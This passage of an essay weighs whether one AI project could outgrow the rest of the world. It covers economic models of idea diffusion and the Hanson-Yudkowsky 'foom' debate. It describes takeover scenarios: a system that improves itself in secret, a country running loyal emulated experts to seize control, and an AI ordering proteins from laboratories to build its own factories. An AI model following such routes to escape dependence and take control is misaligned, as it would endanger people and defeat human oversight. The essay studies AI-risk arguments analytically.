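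Both terms of the product matter, because if σ is close to zero, growth is hardly faster than μ, however often people meet. Lucas and Moll could make discoveries as rare as they liked because theirs came from a thick-tailed stock and were occasionally enormous. Luttmer's discoveries are small and arrive constantly, so they add almost no growth if they hardly vary. How much growth we attribute to learning from others therefore depends on how large we assume discoveries are, even when people meet equally often.

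Luttmer also describes an economy in which nobody can learn from the top firms. Failing firms close, and each new firm starts out slightly better than the one it replaces. If 4 per cent of firms close each year and their replacements start about 25 per cent ahead, growth rises by roughly 1 percentage point. Some of the new firms later get lucky and rise to the top. Such an economy would still grow if the leader kept all its methods secret, and the leader itself would grow on average only at rate μ.

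Francisco Buera and Ezra Oberfield combined Kortum's draws with learning in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas* (2020). A new method in their model has an original part, which is a draw from a power law, and a part that comes from an existing method with productivity q. Its productivity is the original part multiplied by q^β. When β = 0, existing methods do not help and the model reduces to Kortum's. For β between 0 and 1, the growth rate is

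θn / (1 − β).

With θ = 0.5 and draws growing by 2 per cent a year, growth is 1 per cent if β = 0 and 2 per cent if β = 0.5. Building on existing methods would account for half of growth when β = 0.5.

In *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2021), firms can innovate, adopt a technology from others, or simply produce. Innovation widens the technological gaps between firms, and adoption narrows them. In the long run the economy grows at the rate of its fastest innovators, so adoption affects growth only by changing the incentive to innovate. For example, innovators may earn licence fees from adopters, and the option of copying later may alter how much a firm invests now. In the earlier *Catch-Up and Fall-Back Through Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2012), copying is easier for agents that are further behind. Agents then sort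 themselves into innovators and imitators, and a rich country might even have reason to fall behind and copy.

Learning from others, which drives growth in Lucas and Moll's model, therefore plays only a minor part in the 2021 model. Benhabib and his colleagues have the safer position here, because average productivity in a finite population cannot grow faster than the highest productivity forever. Learning can affect long-run growth only if it also raises the highest productivity. It does so in Luttmer's model, where other producers copy one producer's lucky discovery and some of them improve on it.

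### Combining existing ideas

The models above leave open what new ideas consist of. Martin Weitzman proposed in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones, as when a plant breeder crosses existing varieties to get a new one. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. If a fixed fraction of pairs were useful, and each useful pair became an idea that people could combine again, the stock of ideas would grow faster than exponentially.

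Weitzman concluded that potential ideas would eventually become so plentiful that growth would depend on the capacity to process them, because developing and testing each combination of ideas takes time and money.

Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) connected this with Kortum's work. Kortum needed a power law because the number of draws in his model grows only exponentially. Jones instead counted all possible recipes, of which N ingredients allow 2^N, since each ingredient is either in or out.

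With so many draws, steady growth no longer requires a thick-tailed distribution of productivity. If the productivity of recipes is distributed exponentially, very good recipes are much rarer than under a power law, and the best of K draws rises only with the logarithm of K. But N ingredients make 2^N recipes, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N. So if the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, and researchers examine all the recipes, productivity also grows by 2 per cent a year.

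The logarithm also limits the benefit of contact between groups. Suppose two groups each know 50 ingredients, with none in common. If they pool them, the number of possible recipes rises from 2^50 to 2^100, about a thousand trillion times as many as either group had alone, but the best recipe is only about twice as good. Counting the possible combinations can therefore greatly overstate what a group loses by being isolated.

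Testing capacity limits how much growth can come from combining ingredients into new recipes. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, which a laboratory might be able to test. Testing all the recipes from 100 ingredients would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests a second. A laboratory that doubled its testing capacity every two years could fully explore only one more ingredient every two years. If the productivity of recipes followed an exponential distribution, overall productivity would then rise by a constant amount every two years, so its growth rate would fall. To keep productivity growing at 5 per cent a year from 100 ingredients, the laboratory would have to test the recipes from 105 ingredients the following year, about 32 times as many.

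Researchers use theory to choose which recipes to test. A chemist can rule out millions of compounds with a little theory, and this may matter more than the speed of the tests. In recombination, contact with others is useful as a source of ingredients, but an agent that already knows the ingredients can combine them alone. Its progress then depends on how well it chooses what to test and how many tests it can run.

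### An agent with no one to learn from

The table compares long-run growth in each model with growth for an agent cut off from everyone else. Most entries in the last column are inferences from the equations, because these economists were mainly interested in whole populations.

| Model | Growth when people learn from one another | Growth of an agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Moll, without discovery | αθ | Zero from the start |
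| Lucas and Moll, with discoveries at a constant rate | αθ | Falls towards zero |
| Kortum | θn | θn, if the agent's own draws grow at rate n |
| Luttmer | μ + σ√(2α) | μ |
| Buera and Oberfield | θn / (1 − β) | The same if the agent can build on its own methods, θn if it cannot |
| Benhabib and colleagues | Rate of the fastest innovators | The agent's own rate of innovation |
| Recombination | Depends on ingredients and testing | Depends on the agent's own ingredients and testing |

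A lone agent can match the group's growth rate but remain far less productive, as under Jones's equation. In Kortum's model with θ = 0.5, an agent with 1 per cent of all draws ends up with about 10 per cent of the whole group's productivity. In Buera and Oberfield's model with β = 0.5, it ends up with 1 per cent, even if it can build on its own methods. Isolation lowers an agent's productivity more when each idea depends more heavily on earlier ones.

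In some of these models, a lone agent stalls because it cannot reuse its own earlier methods. Buera and Oberfield's equation allows the existing method q to be the producer's own. Luttmer's producers, however, cannot return to an old method when a new one turns out worse, so with μ = 0 a producer working alone makes no progress on average. If that producer kept records and, once a year, went back to last year's method whenever this year's was worse, chance movements in productivity of 10 per cent a year would let it gain about 4 per cent a year without any help. This estimate is probably too high, because productivity also falls for reasons that an old method cannot fix, such as the closure of a supplier. But the calculation shows that producers in Luttmer's model need other people partly because they keep no records.

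These models also assume that each agent has one mind and one history. A company with two teams that experiment independently is closer to Luttmer's pair of producers, who got half of the gain available in an unlimited population. The teams could compare results far more often than once in 25 years, which would raise the gain. But the gain also depends on their discoveries being different. If the teams had the same training and read the same papers, and the chance movements in their productivity therefore had a correlation of 0.75, the gain from each comparison would be half as large as if those movements were independent.

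## The case that no single project can outgrow the rest of the world

An agent working alone can still make progress in several of these models, but Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that a small agent is very unlikely to make progress faster than everyone else put together. He first made the case at length in an exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who disagreed. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" is a nickname for the sudden growth in dispute.

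Hanson doubts that a "local explosion" will happen. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces his description of one, from the book *The Age of Em*, in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In this scenario, one AI system and a small supporting team start with few resources by world standards. They find a large improvement in the system's design, which helps them find several more. Within days or months, the system becomes better than the rest of the world combined at innovating, or at stealing, and takes over.

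A project that starts with a millionth of the world's resources would need twenty doublings to match the rest of the world. To do so in eight weeks, it would have to double about every three days, roughly 2,000 times as fast as the world economy, which doubles about every fifteen years.

Hanson's argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Ability at a wide range of tasks comes from many separate parts.
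2. Improving those parts takes thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users.
3. Better tools make it easier to build still better ones, but they help outsiders almost as much as they help the project.
4. A project that hides its discoveries gives up revenue and outside help.
5. Therefore a project with a tiny share of the world's resources cannot out-innovate the rest of the world.

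### Ability as a collection of parts

Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. Brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, each specialised for part of the work. He thinks a system probably needs thousands of good modules to perform well across a wide range of tasks. It would need far better versions of that many modules to be a far better innovator than everyone else over the same range. He considers building them too much for a single project, even one as large as those that built the first nuclear weapons.

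People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. One general ability could explain this pattern, but Hanson argues that separate modules would also produce it. If each person has 100 modules of independently varying quality and each task uses 50 of them, two tasks picked at random would share about 25 modules, so people's scores on them would have a correlation of about 0.5.

Hanson compares minds to cities. The land in and around New York was worth an estimated $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organised, but nobody understands in depth why it works so well. Someone with a complete theory of cities could build a better one on cheap land and make trillions. He does not expect this to happen, because a city works well when thousands of details are right, and he thinks the same is true of minds.

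His other comparison is with industry, which needed thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in different places to use them. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have wrongly pictured a blacksmith building an industry in his workshop and using it to rule the town.

These comparisons illustrate Hanson's view more than they support it, since they assume that a mind is like a city or an industry. His more direct evidence comes from the nine years he spent in AI research, until the mid-1990s. He never saw a system's architecture, or overall design, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable designs. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said he could change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system, or important differences in architecture between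 human brains and those of other primates. He thinks that several modest changes to the brain allowed humans to share what they learned, and that this sharing gave them most of their advantage.

Hanson contrasts architecture with content, the mass of smaller features and knowledge that a system contains. Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could revise some of its own rules, and concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they had so little knowledge. He then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible, and in 2008 he dismissed the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture as "pure fantasy".

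That remark was wrong about how the content would get into the machine. Large language models such as ChatGPT acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text, without anyone entering the facts by hand. Hanson had also said that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what humans already know, and this was closer to the truth, because millions of people wrote the text. But dependence on this inheritance does not by itself hold a project back, because a newcomer can collect much of the same text as everyone else.

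*The Age of Em* lists fifteen reasons for doubting a local explosion, several of them about research in general. Hanson writes, for example, that a few geniuses do not produce most research progress, and that research is underfunded but not vastly so. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than his wording suggests. Muehlhauser agreed, although he considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea.

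### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another and plans to spend millions improving them. It will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. People have always used tools to make better tools, but he counts at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

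The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of improving computers. His team built many of the tools he had in mind, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart had an early lead in a very general technology and a deliberate plan for using tools to improve tools, though he never claimed that his team would take over the world. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

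Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Besides a few big insights, most tools need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He thinks no small team could have supplied them all.

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Engelbart showed his work in public, so the case did not test what a secretive team could do. His tools also did not take over the engineers' work, and Yudkowsky argued that they sped up the next round of improvements too little for the gains to build on each other. Either a lack of small insights or a lack of strong feedback could explain the team's failure.

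### Feedback and secrecy

Hanson accepts that better software makes it easier to write more software. But programmers outside any one project have good software too. If the feedback is nearly as strong for them, it speeds up everyone's progress and gives that project little advantage. He also distrusts models that include only two factors, each speeding up the other, and leave out diminishing returns. In real economies dozens of factors change together, with several such loops among them, and the combined effect has usually been steady exponential growth.

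The idea production function supports Hanson's argument. In the earlier calculation, a group with 1 per cent of the world's researchers read everyone else's work and published nothing, and its lead settled at about 1 per cent. Hanson imagined twenty insights, each of which doubled a project's effectiveness and helped it just enough to find the next. Together they would make the project about a million times as effective, which he thought was still nowhere near enough.

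He didn't explain why, but the same calculation suggests a reason. If a project had a millionth of the world's researchers and made each a million times as productive, it would match the research capacity of everyone else. It would then be like the secretive group with half of the world's researchers, whose lead settled at 47 per cent if φ = −2 and grew without limit if φ = 1. A project would do better if the insights never stopped, because its research capacity would keep growing. Hanson asks for evidence that a long, dense series of such insights exists, and says he saw no sign of one in AI research.

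An innovator usually sells access to an improvement, which pays for the next project and lets others build on the last. A project that isolates itself to keep its discoveries secret stops others from using them, but it also loses the revenue it needs to grow. Hanson thinks futurists routinely underestimate this dependence on the outside world. For instance, they imagine self-sufficient colonies in space, even though hardly anyone wants to build colonies under the sea or in Antarctica, which would be easier. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but small groups that trade also improve and remain far ahead.

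This is the weakest of the four premises. A seller does not always have to reveal how a product works. Customers can use copy-protected software, Romer's example, without learning its design. A company could also keep its best research tools secret and earn revenue from its other products, though it would lose whatever outsiders might have contributed to those tools.

### What widens or narrows the gap between competitors

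Hanson also asked in 2008 what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others when several firms race to build the next generation of a product. He arrived at fifteen factors:

| Factor | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Widens it |
| Past wins that make the next win easier | Widen it |
| Valuable resources that are cheap to seize and defend | Widen it |
| More competitors | The best beats the second-best by less, and the average by more |
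| More time or money spent before the result | Widens it |
| Quality that depends on a few crucial choices | Widens it |
| Firms that need inputs from one another | Narrow it |
| Information leaks | Narrow it |
| Shared standards | Narrow it, by making leaks easier to understand and use |
| Legal barriers to sharing | Widen it |
| Antitrust action | Narrows it |
| Firms that own shares in one another | They mind losing less, but share more information |
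| Many separate niches | Let several competitors survive |
| Buyers who are sensitive to quality | Widen the gap in sales |
| Users who want the same product as other users | Widen the gap in sales, whatever the quality |

(For the last two, Hanson names the factor without stating a direction.)

Hanson gives most weight to information leaks and shared standards, and uses them to explain why some leads in history were much larger than others. The form of life we descend from seems to have eliminated every trace of any rival, and humans left the other primates far behind. Farmers and industrialists gained much smaller leads over their neighbours. Hanson argues that this is because a farmer in the next valley could copy a better plough, whereas a chimpanzee could not copy a human invention.

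This pattern rests on only four cases, which differ in many other ways. It also makes the argument depend on whether one AI project could use what leaked from another, which nobody knew in 2008. Yudkowsky thought this would be difficult because systems with different designs store what they learn in incompatible forms. Hanson answered that new technologies start in many incompatible versions and then converge. People tried steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail before settling on the designs that now seem obvious. He said that commercial developers have strong reasons to adopt common standards, and that those who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share improvements.

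### Vinding's two models of intelligence

The writer Magnus Vinding offers a related argument based on two meanings of "intelligence", which can refer to an individual's cognitive abilities or to the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Achieving goals takes more than cognitive abilities, although people often assume that those abilities largely determine success. For example, nobody can put up a large building or send a spacecraft to the Moon by thinking alone.

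Vinding describes two simplified models at opposite ends of a spectrum. In Model 1, human cognitive abilities are by far the main limit on technological progress, so progress takes off once machines surpass them. In Model 2, they are one limit among many, because progress also depends on scientific instruments, mines, factories, energy and transport. Each generation of tools helps people make the next, so in this model recursive self-improvement was already happening in 1500, across the whole set of tools.

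Model 2 implies that faster thinking alone has a limited effect. Suppose that thinking takes half the time needed to develop a new engine, and building and testing prototypes takes the other half. Software that did all the thinking instantly would only halve the total time. To reduce it further, the software's owner would also have to speed up the building and testing.

Vinding finds Model 2 more plausible, partly because of history. Human brains have not become noticeably larger in the past 20,000 years, and some groups before then may have had brains 15 to 20 per cent larger than today's average. Over the same 20,000 years, society's tools and shared knowledge have changed greatly. He also points out that computers have been superhuman at arithmetic and memory for decades, while world economic growth has slowed from above 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s.

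He treats the slowdown as weak evidence, and it has another possible explanation. In Jones's model, growth depends on the supply of research labour, which calculators and databases assist but do not replace, so growth slows when the number of researchers grows more slowly. A machine that could do the researchers' whole job would remove that limit.

The historical evidence is better, but it shows only that inventors need society's tools, not that they must own or invent them. A project can buy laboratory equipment and hire a factory. Model 2 therefore implies that a project would depend on suppliers, who could slow it down or refuse to sell to it. This dependence would protect the rest of the world only until the project could build substitutes.

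### What Hanson concedes

Vinding expects growth to continue roughly along existing trends, but Hanson does not. His *AI Risk Again*, written after the release of ChatGPT, says that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition of about a decade within the next few centuries. The economy may then double every few months or faster, most likely because of AI. Hanson accepts that such growth could be very uneven, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether it would happen inside one small project.

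He accepts that a single underlying innovation probably lay behind each of the human, farming and industrial revolutions. But these were the three biggest innovations in human history, and large parts of the world grew together each time. For a local explosion, the project would also have to keep others from using its discovery, and the system would have to manage the huge coordination problems inside an organisation that had suddenly become larger than the rest of the world.

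Hanson's essay *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) argues that very large single advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. On this argument, a technology with all three properties must be rarer still. If each property occurred in one technology in ten, independently of the others, one in a thousand would have all three. But the properties may well go together. A discovery that improved almost every ability would also be a large advance, and its owner would have an unusually strong reason to hide it. If the properties always occurred together, one technology in ten would have all three.

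In 2008 Hanson put the chance of a sudden local takeover below 1 per cent, and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Hanson's 2023 essay gives "much less than one percent", but for a longer chain of events in which the system's goals also change radically and its owners fail to notice. The lower figure therefore does not show that he now thinks a takeover less likely.

Hanson came closest to accepting a sudden jump with brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed model of a particular person's brain. An emulation would have little value until it worked, but then it could do a person's job and its owner could copy it. Hanson said that if computers were already cheap when one group made the last breakthrough, that group could gain enormous wealth. He still expected strong competition. He thought dozens of groups would try once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success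 cost less than a billion dollars, and he could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

However, even a one-year lead may be large when growth is this fast. A leader that reached the new growth rate a year before anyone else would grow sixteenfold in that year if it doubled every three months, and about 4,000-fold if it doubled every month. Hanson's reassurance about short leads therefore holds only if followers catch up faster as growth speeds up.

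Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 exchange, raised a different objection. He imagined a leading country that controlled much of the world's computing hardware and filled it with fast copies of a few loyal experts. The copies would improve their own technology in secret, and the country could then take control of the rest of the world. Hanson replied that human projects leak information and that copies would quarrel, as twins and ideologues do. But he had already accepted that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, and he agreed that an economically powerful dictator might run such a project.

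The main argument does not apply to Shulman's country, because the country does not start small. The premise about small insights, for example, is a much stronger objection to a team of twenty than to a company that employs a third of the world's AI researchers. Such a company would already contain much of the community that Hanson says innovation needs, and it would not have to grow a millionfold in a few weeks. If it had a third of the world's research capacity, doubling twice relative to everyone else would give it twice as much as the rest of the world combined.

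## The case that one system could supply its own ideas

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that an AI system could start with much less research capacity than a country that has a third of the world's total, and still outgrow everyone else. In his account, people depend on a large community of innovators mainly because nobody can enlarge, speed up or copy a human brain. A machine without these limits might do by itself the research that now takes a whole society.

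### The limits of human researchers

When a problem is too big for one person, people usually bring in others to help. Each of them needs many years of schooling, much of it spent learning what the others already know. They then have to explain their ideas in speech and writing, and listeners spend much of their effort rebuilding thoughts the speaker has already had. The owner of an AI system could instead copy everything the system had learned onto another computer. In the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky republished, Yudkowsky contrasts a thousand scientists who have collectively read all the papers in a field with a single mind that has read them all and can connect them directly.

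Yudkowsky illustrates how poorly people combine their abilities with a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and five strong players advised them. The crowd played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov still won after four months. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's discussions, and he accepts that this weakens the example. The game also differs from research, because researchers can divide up the work while a chess crowd has to choose one move at a time.

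He puts the raw capacity of all human brains at about 10^26 operations per second, but little of it goes into any one research problem. If one person in 100,000 worked on a problem for a quarter of the time, it would receive 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second, before allowing for duplicated work. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as people effectively apply to the problems that matter for improving AI, but he does not calculate this.

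He also thinks that science gains very little from additional scientists. The world had far more of them between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, but in his judgement it did not change any faster. The idea production function allows two explanations. One is that λ is low because people communicate badly and repeat one another's work, in which case a machine might do much better. The other is that φ is low because people have already found the easy ideas, and a machine would face the same difficulty. The data on research effort and growth cannot separate the two.

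### Chimpanzees and countries

Yudkowsky thinks the spread of ideas across borders stops the leading country from pulling further and further ahead, as it otherwise might if knowledge helps people find more knowledge. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3 per cent. He attributes the difference to China's easy access to ideas that other countries had already found.

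Human ancestors, by contrast, pulled away from chimpanzees. A gene that improved a human ancestor's brain could not pass to a chimpanzee, so chimpanzees fell further behind with each improvement. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI system could pull away in the same way if its improvements did not reach anyone else.

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) makes an earlier version of the comparison, in a dialogue between two observers who have never seen intelligence before and are discussing early humans. One expects chimpanzees to keep up, because they share 95 per cent of their genes with humans and could trade ideas even if they were worse at everything. The other answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything it could give in return would be worth. Yudkowsky agreed with a reader that this was only a surface analogy. He wanted to show how absurd the effects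 of intelligence would have seemed beforehand.

Hanson replied that people, unlike chimpanzees, can copy one another's innovations, and asked what would stop one AI system's discoveries from reaching the others.

Yudkowsky's main answer was that different designs are incompatible. In the 2008 exchange he added that programmers building a new system usually find it easier to have it learn from raw data than to transplant what another system has learned. He also argued that humans would fall behind even if AI systems shared everything with one another, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Humanity would then be like a country in which no one can invest. That would be grave for people, but the AI systems would have advanced together, so no single agent would have outgrown the rest.

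By 2013 Yudkowsky had come to take the idea of many systems growing together more seriously, partly because chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to share their code, and partly because of Hanson's argument that designs converge. He still thought it more likely that one system would pull ahead.

The comparison with chimpanzees is also weaker if, as Hanson thinks, humans owe most of their lead to sharing what they learn rather than to the power of each brain. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the difference a step from zero to one, which cannot happen twice. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have taken only the first part of that step. For example, they cannot transfer a complete skill from one head to another, and the printing press brought large gains long after people had learned to speak and write. But he accepts that the first 1 per cent of the step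 may have been worth more than the rest, and that it is hard to settle the question from growth records alone.

Vinding's objection is strong here because humans, the winners in this comparison, were a large population whose members learned from one another. The history of humans and chimpanzees shows that a barrier to copying can let a lead grow, but not that a mind with nobody to learn from would do well.

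### When improvements help the improver

Yudkowsky compares an AI system's self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the activity doubled every two minutes. Had k been slightly below 1, the activity would have levelled off. For an AI system, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky stresses that nobody knows enough about minds to calculate it.

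People have used farming, science and computers to support more researchers and give them better tools, but they have not been able to use these advances to build themselves better brains. An AI system that found a better way of thinking could immediately use it to look for a still better one.

The idea production function gives a simple version of this feedback. Suppose that an AI system does all the research on a fixed set of computers, and that doubling the stock of ideas makes it twice as productive a researcher. Research labour is then proportional to A, and dividing both sides of the equation by A gives

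growth rate of A = θ A^ε, where ε = λ + φ − 1.

The constant θ now includes the amount of computing power. The feedback exponent, ε, measures how the growth rate changes as the stock of ideas rises. Growth speeds up if ε is above zero and slows down if ε is below zero.

The estimates of φ given earlier lead to opposite results. For Moore's law, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.8, ε is 0.8, so each doubling would take only 57 per cent as long as the one before. If growth began at its historical pace, infinitely many doublings would take less than four years in total, though physical limits would intervene long before then. For the economy as a whole, with φ = −2, ε is also −2, and each doubling would take four times as long as the one before.

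Yudkowsky asks, mainly as an illustration, what would happen to Moore's law if computers did the research. Better chips need new factories, which take years to build. He expects more from better algorithms, which a system could run on the computers it already has. The relevant φ is therefore the one for research into thinking, which may differ from both of these figures.

His evidence that such research does not become steeply harder comes from evolution. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, he argues, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. But the two steps may not have been equally large, and he acknowledges that natural selection probably put more pressure on intelligence as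 time went on. Evolution also tries random changes, while engineers can look for the easy improvements first, which leaves the harder ones for later.

### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of outside help into a simple form in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, the effort comes from the project's staff and from people outside it, whose discoveries the staff can use. As the system becomes more capable, it contributes more of the effort. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which the system contributes most of it.

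Before the crossover, a project cut off from the outside world might lose most of its progress. Afterwards it would lose less than half, and that proportion would keep falling. But the crossover alone would not make growth explosive. If recalcitrance stayed constant and the system's effort were proportional to its capability, the system would eventually improve by a constant percentage each year. For that rate to rise, further improvements would have to get easier, or the system's effort would have to grow faster than its capability.

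Other projects could also reach the crossover, so the size of the leader's head start matters. Bostrom looked at past races to develop strategically important technologies and found that the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union.

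He then imagined an AI project that takes nine months to get from human-level ability to the crossover, and three more to become far more capable than any human. A competitor six months behind would still be three months short of the crossover when the leader finished. If the same progress took ten years, the two projects would overlap for nearly all of it.

Yudkowsky described a more extreme case in his 2008 posts. If computer emulations of human researchers ran 10,000 times as fast as people, a fifty-minute lead would give them almost a year to think. They might find the next improvement before anyone else had the previous one.

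Both examples depend on rapid progress, which they assume, and both ignore what the follower could copy in the meantime. Under those assumptions, they support the earlier objection to Hanson that even a short lead can be decisive when growth is fast.

### Machines as researchers

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined automated research in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Charles Jones's earlier model tied long-run growth to the number of human researchers. If machines can do research, an economy can use its output to buy more of them. The ideas they produce raise output, which pays for more machines.

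One version of their model has two equations. With A measured by productivity, they are

output = A K^α L^(1−α)

dA/dt = θ K^β S^λ A^φ.

K is capital, which includes the machines, L is the labour that makes goods, and S is the number of human researchers. The exponents α and β give the importance of capital in making goods and in finding ideas. Growth accelerates without limit if

β / ((1−α)(1−φ)) > 1.

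The left-hand side is the further percentage rise in the stock of ideas that results from an initial 1 per cent rise. The initial rise eventually increases capital by 1/(1−α) per cent, because the extra output allows investment in more machines, which raise output again. Each 1 per cent of extra capital then raises the stock of ideas by β/(1−φ) per cent. If the further rise in ideas exceeds 1 per cent, each round is larger than the last.

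If machines do all the research, β = 1. Assume also that α is one third, a common figure for the economy. With φ = 0, a gain of 1 per cent leads to a further gain of 1.5 per cent, and growth explodes. With φ = −2, the further gain is 0.5 per cent, so growth doesn't explode even though research is fully automatic. People still make the goods, and each extra machine adds less than the one before. If machines also made all the goods, α would be 1, and growth would accelerate even with φ = −2.

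Most research consists of many tasks, and some may resist automation. Suppose a laboratory has 100 people working on 100 tasks, one on each, and every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. If machines with unlimited capacity take over 90 of the tasks, the 90 people who did them can move to the other ten. Each of those tasks then has ten people, so the laboratory can do ten times as much research. Making the machines faster would not increase this. If only one task remained, the gain would be a hundredfold, and if none remained, the gain would have no limit.

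Aghion and his colleagues use a less rigid version of this idea and conclude that growth may depend on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. In their model, steady automation can produce steady rather than explosive growth. If machines took over 3 per cent of the laboratory's remaining tasks each year, its capacity would rise by about 3 per cent a year, much as if it had kept hiring.

Yudkowsky suggests that thinking is the bottleneck where research equipment sits idle. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which implies that faster researchers would speed up the work. But astronomers schedule every minute of a large telescope's time, so thinking twice as fast would help them little. He expects an AI system to invest in whatever was holding it back. But he concedes that building instruments takes much longer than rewriting algorithms, so the need for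 new instruments could slow a rapid takeoff.

The model of automated research covers a whole economy and does not specify who owns the machines. If every company could buy equally good machines, all companies would speed up together. One company would pull ahead only if it had better machines, or many more of them, and could keep that advantage.

### Outgrowing the world through trade

Hanson's premise about secrecy implies that a project must either hide its discoveries and forgo revenue, or sell them and help its competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who used to work at OpenAI, argues that a company could avoid this choice by keeping its best systems for its own research and selling weaker ones, and that it could still outgrow the rest of the world through trade.

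Trade can help both sides and still change their relative size. Suppose a company produces 1 unit of output, the rest of the world produces 99, and the company's systems make another 10 units possible. If the two sides split the gain equally, the company grows from 1 unit to 6 and the rest of the world from 99 to 104, so the company's size relative to the rest of the world increases about sixfold.

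Even with a small share of the gains, the company would at first grow faster than the rest of the world. If it kept only 2.2 per cent of the 10 units, Nordhaus's figure for American innovators, it would grow by 22 per cent and the rest of the world by about 10 per cent. But its share of world output would stop rising at 2.2 per cent, because its share of the gains would then be no larger than its share of the economy. To become larger than everyone else combined, it would have to capture more than half of all the gains.

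Selling weaker systems probably wouldn't be enough for this, because competitors with similar products would push prices down. The company would also have to use its best systems to make drugs, chips and other goods itself, across much of the economy. So under Kokotajlo's argument, a company can avoid choosing between secrecy and revenue only if its private systems stay well ahead of those its competitors can offer.

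### What a system could not read

People work together partly to get round the limits of their own brains, but a system without those limits might still need other people. It could read everything that others had published, and, as the earlier calculation showed, a group that reads everyone else's work does far better than an isolated one. Its own growing research capacity could then widen its lead. (Whether copies of one system would think differently enough from one another is a separate difficulty.)

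But much practical knowledge is never written down. A technician may know from the sound of a pump that a batch of chips is about to fail, and a nurse may know why patients stop taking a certain drug. More copies of the same system, all with the same library, would not learn such things just by thinking. The system's owner would have to buy the knowledge, hire the people who have it, or repeat the experience they learned it from.

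Hanson makes this point in *Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay he quoted in the 2008 exchange. He writes that modern economies hold their knowledge in software, equipment and workers trained for particular jobs. A machine that could make everything it needed would also have to check quality, dispose of waste and recover from its own errors. Living cells do much of this themselves, but modern factories rely on outside suppliers and trained workers.

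Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He wrote that a company that buys its chips and electricity can't improve the chips or make the electricity cheaper, so its improvements can build on one another only in the work it does itself. This is why he thought a technology that could make almost anything from atoms was so important. A project that controlled it would no longer need most of its suppliers and could use each new design without waiting for a factory.

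Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes how he thinks a project might reach that point. In his scenario, the system works out how to design proteins, then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. The laboratories' skills matter a great deal at the start, but the system can pay for their work without learning those skills itself. After a few orders, it uses the resulting proteins to build its own molecular factories and no longer depends on other people.

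As Yudkowsky describes it, Hanson usually asks why an obstacle that holds people back would not also hold back an AI system. Most companies could learn to make more of their own supplies, but they buy them because specialists make them better and more cheaply. An AI system would have the same reason to keep buying, and while it did, its suppliers would keep the practical knowledge and go on improving their products. If it learned faster than a human company, it could replace its suppliers sooner, but it would still have to wait for each physical test. Its need for other people's ideas would probably disappear first in software, where it could run the tests itself, and last in industries where each trial takes months.

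## The case that it depends on how fast ideas spread

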